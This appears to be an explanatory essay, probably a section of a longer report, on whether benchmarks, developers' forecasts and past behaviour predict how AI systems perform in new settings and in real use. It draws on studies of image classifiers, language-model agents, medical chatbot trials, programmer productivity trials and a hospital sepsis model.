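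Chance is a lenient standard for yes-or-no questions. If a model succeeds at 16 of 20 tasks, a developer who always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time without understanding the model. Chan suggests comparing developers instead with a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Shan and colleagues' results suggest adding a language model given only the system's name, since a developer who can't beat its forecast has shown no special insight.

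Chan objects that a regulator could simply run the additional tests. If the model passes them all, it may not matter that the developer expected something else. This objection is persuasive when tests are cheap and cover most of what the model will do. Predictions are more useful when tests are expensive or leave out much of what the model will do, because a developer who was often wrong about test results is probably also wrong about untested situations. Nearly everyone might also predict badly. Scoring each developer would then reveal little about any one of them, although the general result would be worth knowing.

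The scoring rule could also create bad incentives. A regulator will worry most about developers who underestimate what a model can do, but if it penalises only that mistake, developers will learn to exaggerate. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind each prediction as well, or penalising developers who overestimate consistently across many evaluations. A penalty such as the Brier score would treat both mistakes alike, even though one of them may be much more dangerous.

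OpenAI did something similar voluntarily when it registered its forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour and later published how far off they were. It chose the behaviours and the method itself, so its test was easier than the one Chan proposes, but outsiders still learned which kinds of forecast to trust. The test was harder in one respect, because OpenAI had to predict behaviour in real use, where both the model and its users' requests could surprise it. Chan's evaluations cover only how a model responds to conditions the regulator has chosen, so a developer could predict every result correctly without knowing what people will ask the model to do.

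## Whether past behaviour settles behaviour in a changed setting

Benchmark scores, replays and developers' forecasts all rely on how AI systems have behaved in other settings. People who insist on trials doubt that this record can settle what a system will do in a new one, while people who favour prediction think it is often a good enough guide. A mathematical result makes the doubt precise and shows what a forecaster has to assume. Researchers have tested whether those assumptions usually hold in experiments on image classifiers and, more recently, on language models and agents.

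### Two explanations of one record

Bellot, Richens and Everitt proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) that even a complete record of an agent's behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. They assume that the agent behaves as though it had an internal model of cause and effect, and that it picks the decision this model predicts will work best. In such a model, a rule sets each quantity's value from its causes and from unobserved factors. A drug that fixes a patient's blood pressure replaces the rule for blood pressure with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged.

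The other assumptions make the forecaster's task easier. The forecaster knows the agent's goal and the results of every decision in the original setting. The agent is also *grounded*, meaning its beliefs about those results are correct.

Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart before treatment. The system will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives them all healthy blood pressure. The table shows which treatments were observed to work for each type, and which treatments two possible internal models, X and Y, predict will work.

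| Patient type | Healthy blood pressure without the drug | Works without the drug | Works with the drug, by X | Works with the drug, by Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B | B | B |
| 2 | No | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | No | A | B | A |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | B | A |

Without the second drug, B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%. X and Y both predict this, so an agent with either internal model prescribes B. With the second drug, X predicts 80% success for B and 20% for A, whereas Y predicts 40% for B and 80% for A. An agent guided by X therefore keeps prescribing B, and one guided by Y switches to A. Watching the agent only without the second drug cannot show whether it will switch. In this example X is correct, so an agent guided by Y would expect 80% of its patients to recover, but only 20% would.

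The observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative does better under every internal model that fits the record. The record shows how the treatments work for the 40% of patients who already had healthy blood pressure (types 1 and 4). For the other 60%, any result with the drug is possible. B is certain to work for only 40% of patients, while A might work for as many as 80% (type 4 and the other 60%), so B's lead over A could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. A is certain to work for only 20%, while B might work for everyone, so A's lead over B could be as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both figures are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

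The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was already common. Suppose 90% of patients had healthy blood pressure without the drug, and the patients in this group whom B helped made up 70% of all patients, while those whom A helped made up 40%. Even if A worked for everyone in the remaining 10% and B for none of them, B would still lead by 20 percentage points, so the observer could be sure that the agent would not choose A.

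Bellot and colleagues also calculated how the lowest possible leads change with what the observer knows. A figure of −1 means the record provides no information.

| What the observer knows or assumes | B's lead over A | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The agent's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent has a proxy goal, met in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
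| Blood pressure will change in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |
| As above, but healthy blood pressure will rise from 40% to 90% of patients | −0.55 | −1 |

Two other kinds of knowledge narrow the range. One is a record from several settings, especially settings where somebody has already fixed some of the conditions that will change. The other is knowledge of causes, such as knowing that a recorded characteristic accounts for every other link between blood pressure and recovery.

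This result is a stronger argument for trials than the no-free-lunch theorem, which treats every pattern of success and failure as equally likely. Here the agent is competent and the observer knows its goal, yet its past behaviour still doesn't settle what it will do in the new setting. But the result rules out only certainty. A physician with good medical reasons to think Y far less plausible than X could still make a reasonable forecast. The result also covers only inferences from behaviour, so it leaves open whether researchers could tell X from Y by looking inside the system.

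### Saying what differs

If knowledge of causes can narrow the range, forecasters need a way to state that knowledge. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, develop one for medical and social experiments. They complain that researchers usually list the threats to applying a result elsewhere but rarely state the assumptions that would justify doing so. They call a result *transportable* if it can be calculated for a new population from experiments in the old one and observations of the new one.

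Their main tool is a *selection diagram*. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a square points to each quantity that may come about differently in the two places. The researcher assumes that a quantity without a square works the same way in both. If every quantity has a square, the experiments elsewhere are no help.

Suppose a summary tool works well on short patient records and badly on long ones, and a hospital wants to move it from a clinic to a ward:

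| Records | Usable summaries in the clinic | Share of clinic records | Share of ward records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Long | 50% | 20% | 70% |

The clinic's overall rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. If the ward differs only in its mix of records, the forecast for the ward uses the same success rates with the ward's shares:

0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62%.

This forecast can be badly wrong even if every number in the table is right. Long records may be hard in the clinic only because they belong to patients with complicated illnesses. If the ward's software pads every record with routine entries and its patients' illnesses are no more complicated than those in the clinic, the right forecast is still 82%. Counting long and short records can't show whether the length or the illness makes them hard. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with an example in which language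 skills stand in for age, and conclude that transportability (whether a result carries over to a new setting) depends on causes as well as statistics.

Researchers need another formula when the treatment changes the quantity they use for weighting, as when a drug lowers a blood marker. This problem may be common with AI tools, because people change what they ask for once they see what a tool can do.

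Medical statisticians already apply selection diagrams to prediction models. A *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease from smoking and the use of statins, which lower cholesterol. The model can be used in a population with fewer smokers and fewer statin prescriptions, provided no other cause of heart disease differs between the populations.

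*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) includes a similar calculation for language models. It weights test results by the mix of requests expected in use, and assumes that the results for each kind of request stay the same. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) questions whether anyone can justify such weights for open-ended chat, where the requests depend on the users, the interface and the model's own replies. The weights may be easier to justify for a bounded workflow. For example, a hospital can count the records on a ward and has some idea of why they differ from the clinic's.

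Many tests have no established link to real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two well-known collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user requests. Prompts within the collections were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The paper concludes that a model's clean record on such a collection is no evidence of how it will behave in real use without a further assumption connecting the two. However, the real requests came from ordinary users, and attackers' requests may be more similar to the collections.

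### Lower scores, similar rankings

The oldest systematic evidence about changed settings comes from programs that classify photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two standard benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in almost the same order. On ImageNet, a simple formula described the results well:

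new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model with 80% accuracy on the old test would get about 69% on the new one, and a model with 70% would get about 57.5%.

Recht and colleagues suggest that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost recover the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest new images. It seems less likely that the drop came from developers tuning their models to the old test over the years, because later models, which had the most opportunity for such tuning, lost less accuracy than earlier ones. If a careful copy of a test can lower scores this much, a forecaster should expect larger errors in a truly different setting.

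*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and several other kinds of change. Accuracy before and after a change often lay close to a straight line when plotted on a scale stretched near 0% and 100%. For satellite images from later years, the line explained 98% of the variation between models. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it explained 88% among models first trained on ImageNet but only 54% among models trained from scratch.

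Once someone has tested several models in the new setting, the line can predict how another model will do there without a trial. Neither the line nor a table of benchmark scores helps a buyer who would be the first to use any system on a ward.

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' study is medical. The models were trained to detect tumours in tissue samples, then tested on samples from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Among models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue caused much of the change. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The new hospital could not have relied on earlier accuracy to choose a model that would work there.

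Models with higher accuracy in the old setting can even do worse in the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data and irrelevant features can be enough to cause this.

### Cases without answers

A hospital often has many cases from the new setting before anyone has worked out the right answers for them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that such cases can't be used to determine a system's accuracy without an assumption about what has changed.

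Imagine a system that diagnoses a disease whenever a test reading is high. At the old hospital, 20 of every 100 patients have the disease, and all of them have high readings. Of the 80 healthy patients, 20 also have high readings, so the system diagnoses 80 of every 100 patients correctly. At the new hospital, 70 of every 100 patients have high readings, but nobody knows yet who has the disease.

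If the disease causes the high readings, more people may be ill, perhaps because of an outbreak. Suppose all 60 ill patients have high readings, and a quarter of the 40 healthy ones still do. That makes 70 high readings, and the system is right 90% of the time. But if the reading measures a cause of the disease, such as exposure to smoke, a high reading may still mean a 50% chance of illness. The system is then wrong about 35 of the 70 patients with high readings, and its accuracy is 65%. The readings are identical in both cases, so any method that predicts accuracy from only the readings and the old hospital's data will give the same answer for both and be wrong in at least one.

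Garg and colleagues nevertheless developed a method that often works. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time in the old setting, and 80% of its answers there have a confidence above 0.6. If only 70% of its answers in the new setting are above 0.6, the method predicts 70% accuracy. Across many image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead estimates accuracy from how often different models agree on the new cases. Both methods can save a lot of work, but the unlabelled cases alone are not enough to confirm the assumption behind either one.

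### Language models and agents

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt concludes from image benchmarks that models tend to keep their ranking on new data, though their scores do not carry over well. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, and when they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to today's collections of tests for language models. Nobody outside a company knows which tasks its models were trained on, and when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers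 benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much unequal practice matters. They ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after giving every model the same training for each benchmark. Before this training, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. Afterwards, they agreed 88% of the time, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect from a method that needs no training data.

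These results suggest that part of a language model's rank reflects preparation for the test. They are most useful to buyers who will train the chosen model on their own data. A hospital that uses a vendor's model without further training relies on whatever preparation the vendor provided. The 2026 version of *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* says that testing models as released is still useful for judging whether they are ready for deployment. All 61 models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

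For agents, the harness can change as well as the task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used results on part of a benchmark to predict agents' scores and ranks on the whole of it. Predicted and actual ranks had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 throughout. The predicted scores were less reliable, explaining 90% of the variation between agents when one agent was withheld at a time, but 65% when the harness was new. On one web-browsing benchmark, predicting the average score for every agent would have been more accurate. These results support Hardt's distinction between ranks and scores, but the agents had already attempted a good part of the same benchmark.

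A contest with new tasks had a less encouraging result. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, compared agents' scores on public maintenance tasks for industrial equipment with their scores on hidden tasks for unfamiliar kinds of equipment:

| Part of the contest | Entries | Average public score | Average hidden score | Rank correlation |
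|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the work | 20 | 54.0 | 42.7 | 0.69 |
| Carrying it out | 13 | 54.6 | 53.2 | −0.13 |

For carrying out the work, the average score barely changed but the ranking changed greatly, the opposite of what happened with the rebuilt image tests. This evidence is weak because each score came from only 11 scenarios. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each would typically score about 15 points above or below its true rate by luck. All the entries also used the same language model, which probably made them harder to tell apart.

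Past results seem to predict new ones much better when the tasks are similar. Model rankings on *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of the visual skills that agents need, correlated only moderately (0.44 to 0.67) with rankings on three general benchmarks. But results on its spatial planning tasks had a correlation of 0.895 with those on an interactive benchmark that tests a closely related skill. ADeLe's forecasts were also less accurate on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks. In the Exgentic study, rank correlations between six agent benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) notes that in Exgentic's comparison of closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the agent's design did. A buyer without results from similar tasks might therefore do better to consider the model before the agent's design.

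Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging agent leaderboards by their *predictive validity*, which they define as the correlation between ranks on the tested tasks and ranks outside them. They suggest three tests of increasing difficulty:

1. Hold back a random sample of the same tasks.
2. Hold back a whole category, so that results on chillers, for example, have to predict results on hydraulic pumps.
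3. Reword the tasks, rename the equipment or add irrelevant details.

They consider success on the random sample uninformative because the tasks are so similar, but they would consider failure damning. They expect rank correlations below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests, and promise to publish that their position has been refuted if this prediction or their other conditions fail. They cite Recht and colleagues as evidence that rankings break down under modest changes, although that study found the rankings almost unchanged. Their own study is so far only a plan for a preregistered pilot.

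### Forecasts registered before a known change

In most of these experiments, researchers already had both sets of scores when they measured how well results carried over. That makes it possible to choose a change for which the scores fall on a straight line, or a formula that happens to fit. A better test would start with a change that is already scheduled, such as a hospital opening its summary tool to ten new wards. Beforehand, each forecaster would register a prediction for every ward, with a range and the assumption behind it. The hospital would then grade a random sample of summaries from each ward.

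In the reweighting example with the clinic and the ward, someone who expects no change would register a forecast of 82%, and someone who reweights by record length would register 62%. A sample of 100 summaries would have a margin of error of less than 10 percentage points, which is small enough to tell these forecasts apart. One ward would not be enough to judge the two methods, because either could be right there by luck. Testing them on ten wards, or preferably across many hospitals, would show which assumption was usually correct and whether results fell within the stated ranges as often as the forecasters claimed. If forecasts from past behaviour kept failing on wards that the forecasters had not chosen, the supporters of trials would have the better case.

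OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the nearest existing example of predicting behaviour in a changed setting. They tested a change of model more than a change of setting, since users' requests had little time to change. A similar exercise with a new group of users or a new kind of work would be more informative. Its results would still apply best to changes like the ones it included, because a forecaster's past accuracy, like a system's past behaviour, may not carry over to other kinds of change.

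## Whether success at the task means success in use

A forecaster could correctly predict every answer a system will give in a new setting and still be wrong about how much people will benefit from it. Patients decide what to tell a chatbot and whether to follow its advice, and customers cannot use finished code until somebody has checked and released it. Most benchmarks, including the economic benchmarks that imitate paid work, assess only the system's answer. Supporters of trials conclude that only real use can show whether a system helps. Others reply that researchers can measure what users and organisations do and include it in the forecast.

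### Medical advice with and without a person

The best-known evidence is a randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and to choose a course of action, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any source.

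The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Medical exam questions did not predict this result, since all three models did well on them. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did not predict it either, because they got much better results from the chatbots than real people did.

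The participants were acting out someone else's illness, and the models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to what a sick person would get from a chatbot in late 2026. The models' own errors also explain part of the shortfall in choosing an action. But the gap of 60 percentage points in naming a condition arose in the interaction between the model and the user.

Not every trial finds such a gap. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed written cases, and half of the students used a language model. Those with the model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. Medical students may know which details to give the model and which of its suggestions to take seriously, but the two trials differ in too many ways to show that medical training explains the different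 results.

### Forecasts of programmers' time

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) collected forecasts before running a trial of AI tools. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools.

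| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 experts in economics, beforehand | −39% |
| 54 experts in machine learning, beforehand | −38% |
| The programmers, beforehand | −24% |
| The programmers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers expected AI to cut a two-hour task to about 1 hour 31 minutes, but with AI it took about 2 hours 23 minutes. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about whether AI would help. Working with the tools for weeks hardly changed their minds. Stanford's physicians also overestimated how much time their discharge-summary tool saved.

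The benchmarks of the time suggested a large speed-up. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that an agent working alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects. But it typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules, and the programmers' code had to meet all of those standards to be acceptable. The programmers used less than 44% of what the tools generated.

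The result probably reversed with newer tools. METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR calls this very weak evidence about the size of the change. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial often missed the tasks on which AI helped most. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger. A programmer from the first trial describes holding back tasks in that trial too (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*).

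Asking people how much they gain avoids this problem but brings back the earlier one. In METR's May 2026 survey, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's staff, who knew about the gap in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

### From more code to more software

A company might care less about time per task than about how much software it produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have passed review and been added to the main program.

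In the tenth month, pull requests per active programmer at the company reached 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. He and colleagues compared programmers' output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same month, and tied an increase of about 1.5 times to each programmer's own use of AI. The rest of the rise occurred across all programmers at once, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI. The increase tied to a programmer's own use was only about 12% when they first adopted AI, and it grew with use. Short trials can therefore also mislead, because they can end before people have learned to use a tool.

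Meanwhile the number of pull requests in the whole company tripled and the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and reviewers wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo did not rise, but that measure would miss many kinds of defect. *Vibe Coding (2026)*, a review of the field, cites data from 22,000 programmers elsewhere, where bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual output.

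*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched programmers who adopted AI tools with similar programmers from a year earlier. It used data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
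|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A forecast of releases based on lines of code would have been wrong by a factor of 13, and a forecast of customer use would have been even further off. Demirer and colleagues examined four software marketplaces. The number of new applications rose in most of them, but total use of new applications during the applications' first three months did not rise in any. The extra applications may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet.

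### A sepsis warning in other hospitals

An older case shows how the definition of success can make a forecast wrong. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that it had an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

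Part of the disagreement was about what the model should predict. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes to define cases of sepsis. One of the researchers considered that definition too imprecise to matter to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as a warning sign. Physicians order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a warning based on the order may be correct but too late to help.

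The second version of Epic's sepsis model avoids these faults, and Epic's own tests predicted its performance much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's tests. Each health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients.

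Yet most of the warnings were false. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of them, the model flagged about 25, along with 17% of the other 959 patients, or about 163. That means about 13% of the 188 flagged patients had sepsis, and the best of the four systems reached 26%. The correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. That could be enough time to save a life if nurses who have seen many false alarms still respond to the next one. Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of the warnings but not how staff responded to them.

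### What users ask

These cases have different causes. The first is that people don't give a system the request its developers tested. Bean and colleagues gave the models complete scenarios, but patients often left out important details when they described the same scenarios in their own words. A relevant condition came up in only about 70% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when the model had the full text.

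Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how real users differ from simulated ones. They had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model normally plays the customer. Short messages made up 29% of those the people sent, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer. A simulated customer tends to give a name, an email address and an order number at once, while a real one may only ask for help with a return. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

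A better system can partly make up for missing information by asking for it. *CARE-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark of medical advice for patients, includes cases in which the right response is to ask. A model's results on these cases are a better basis than its exam scores for predicting how well it will do with patients.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

Even when the system gives the right answer, the user may not accept it. In the Oxford trial, the model suggested a relevant condition in about 70% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. Participants left out roughly half of the good suggestions, often because these appeared beside wrong ones and they couldn't tell which to believe.

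People may also dislike advice that they understand. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict (2026)*, an exploratory study in urban India, found that participants repeatedly saw advice to rest as a failure to treat them. Several thought a consultation without a prescription had little value. A chatbot would get full marks on a medical benchmark for advice that these patients might ignore.

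Rejecting bad advice matters just as much, and it can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose one tool is right 80% of the time, and its users notice and correct 60% of its mistakes. If they accept all its right answers, the final result is right in 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 92% of cases. A second tool is right 90% of the time, but its mistakes are so plausible that users correct only 10% of them. Its final result is right in 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 91% of cases. Someone who chose by accuracy would pick the second tool and get slightly worse results. Users' beliefs about a tool also affect how closely they check it.

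### The step that limits the result

The third cause is that the people who handle the work after the user may not be able to keep up. If reviewers can check 100 code changes a week and a tool lets programmers write 300, the other 200 wait or go unchecked. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a formula that combines the tool's output and the human work after it at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other.

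A simplified version gives both inputs equal weight:

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

*A* is the amount of code and *H* is the human work of reviewing and releasing it. Both start at 1, and an elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent of −3. If AI doubles *A* and *H* stays the same, output rises by 21%. If *A* grows without limit, the first term vanishes and output rises by only 26%. The first doubling therefore gives most of the possible gain, and a forecast that the next model will write code ten times as fast is little help in predicting releases. The limit rises only if somebody hires more reviewers or AI takes over part of the review, as AI did at the company He and colleagues studied.

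### A product of three rates

When each case must pass every step, the rates multiply. Suppose a hospital has an assistant that always recognises a dangerous combination of drugs if a physician gives it the patient's full list. Physicians give it the full list in 70% of the cases where such a combination is present. They act on 60% of the resulting warnings, and the pharmacy changes the prescription in time in 80% of the cases where they act. The assistant then protects

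0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336,

or about 34 of every 100 patients at risk, although a benchmark would put its accuracy at 100%. A better model couldn't improve this result. Getting physicians to supply the full list in 90% of cases would raise it to 43%.

The calculation is correct only if the hospital measures each rate among the cases that passed the previous step. If it takes the three rates from separate studies, the true result could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. It would be 60% if every warning that physicians would act on concerned a patient with a full list and a prompt pharmacy. It would be 10% if no patient were affected by more than one failure, because 90 of every 100 patients (30 + 40 + 20) would then miss out. Busy wards might well fail at all three steps, so the assumption that the steps are independent needs checking.

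### Measuring the human steps

Supporters of prediction can accept all of this and answer that each rate can be measured, much like a model's accuracy. The sepsis model offers some support for this. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. A hospital knows these figures before it buys the model. However, they help predict how accurate the warnings will be, not how staff will respond to them.

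Researchers have mostly simulated users, with mixed results. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate could change by 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the forecast. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a model to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more realistic, but it resembled people less overall. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) proposes training simulators on real conversations and judging them by how well the resulting assistants do with people, which seems the right test.

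τ-bench counts a task as done if the customer database ends up in the expected state. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures, and they judged a third of the conversations it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Customers can be wrong about what happened in a database, but predicting the benchmark's score is clearly different from predicting whether customers will be satisfied.

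Successful forecasts of results in use are rare. The experts in Becker and colleagues' trial had a detailed description of the study, but on average they got even the direction of the effect wrong. However, they relied on general judgement rather than measured rates for each step. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment (2026)*, a reanalysis of the second trial, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, with a range of 5% to 25% depending on the context. A forecaster would therefore also need to know which tasks and which programmers the tool is for.

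Settling the matter would require forecasts of whole chains of steps. A group of hospitals could give the drug assistant to randomly chosen wards and register three predictions of how many dangerous prescriptions it will prevent. The first forecaster would use only the assistant's accuracy. The second would multiply that accuracy by rates measured in other hospitals: how often physicians ask the assistant, how often they act on its answers and how often the pharmacy completes its step. The third would extrapolate from a two-week pilot on a single ward. The hospitals would compare the predictions with the results after several months, because people use a tool differently as they get used to it. The hospitals would also record each step separately to find out which rate was wrong.

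If the second forecaster did about as well as the third over many such rollouts, hospitals could often skip the pilot. If the rates varied so much between hospitals that the second forecaster did little better than the first, a hospital would still need a trial with its own staff, even if it could accurately predict the system's answers.
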